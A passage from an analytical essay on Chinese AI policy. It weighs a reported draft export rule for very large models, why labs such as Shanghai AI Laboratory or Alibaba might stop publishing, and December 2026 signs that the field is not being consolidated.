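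A halt to publication will be especially easy to misread. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a draft rule on exporting the core technology of models trained on "important data" that either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten by measures such as performance. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are both large enough. The draft exempts open-source technology and would simplify approval for exports that involve it, but a company might still stop publishing its largest models out of caution, or to make money.

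If Shanghai AI Laboratory stopped publishing its models and its senior researchers also stopped appearing on scientific papers, secret work would be a more likely explanation than if Alibaba did the same. The laboratory has little commercial reason to keep its models private, and even Intern-S1-Pro's parameter count is only half the draft's threshold.

In early December 2026, the visible signs pointed away from consolidation. The industry ministry's priorities, as reported by 24 Chasa, ranged from chips and basic algorithms to brain-inspired AI and world models. The number of developers was also growing, which a government preparing to merge them would have little reason to allow. The field had narrowed earlier in the year, but The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reports that three rich, well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry had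 begun developing large models.
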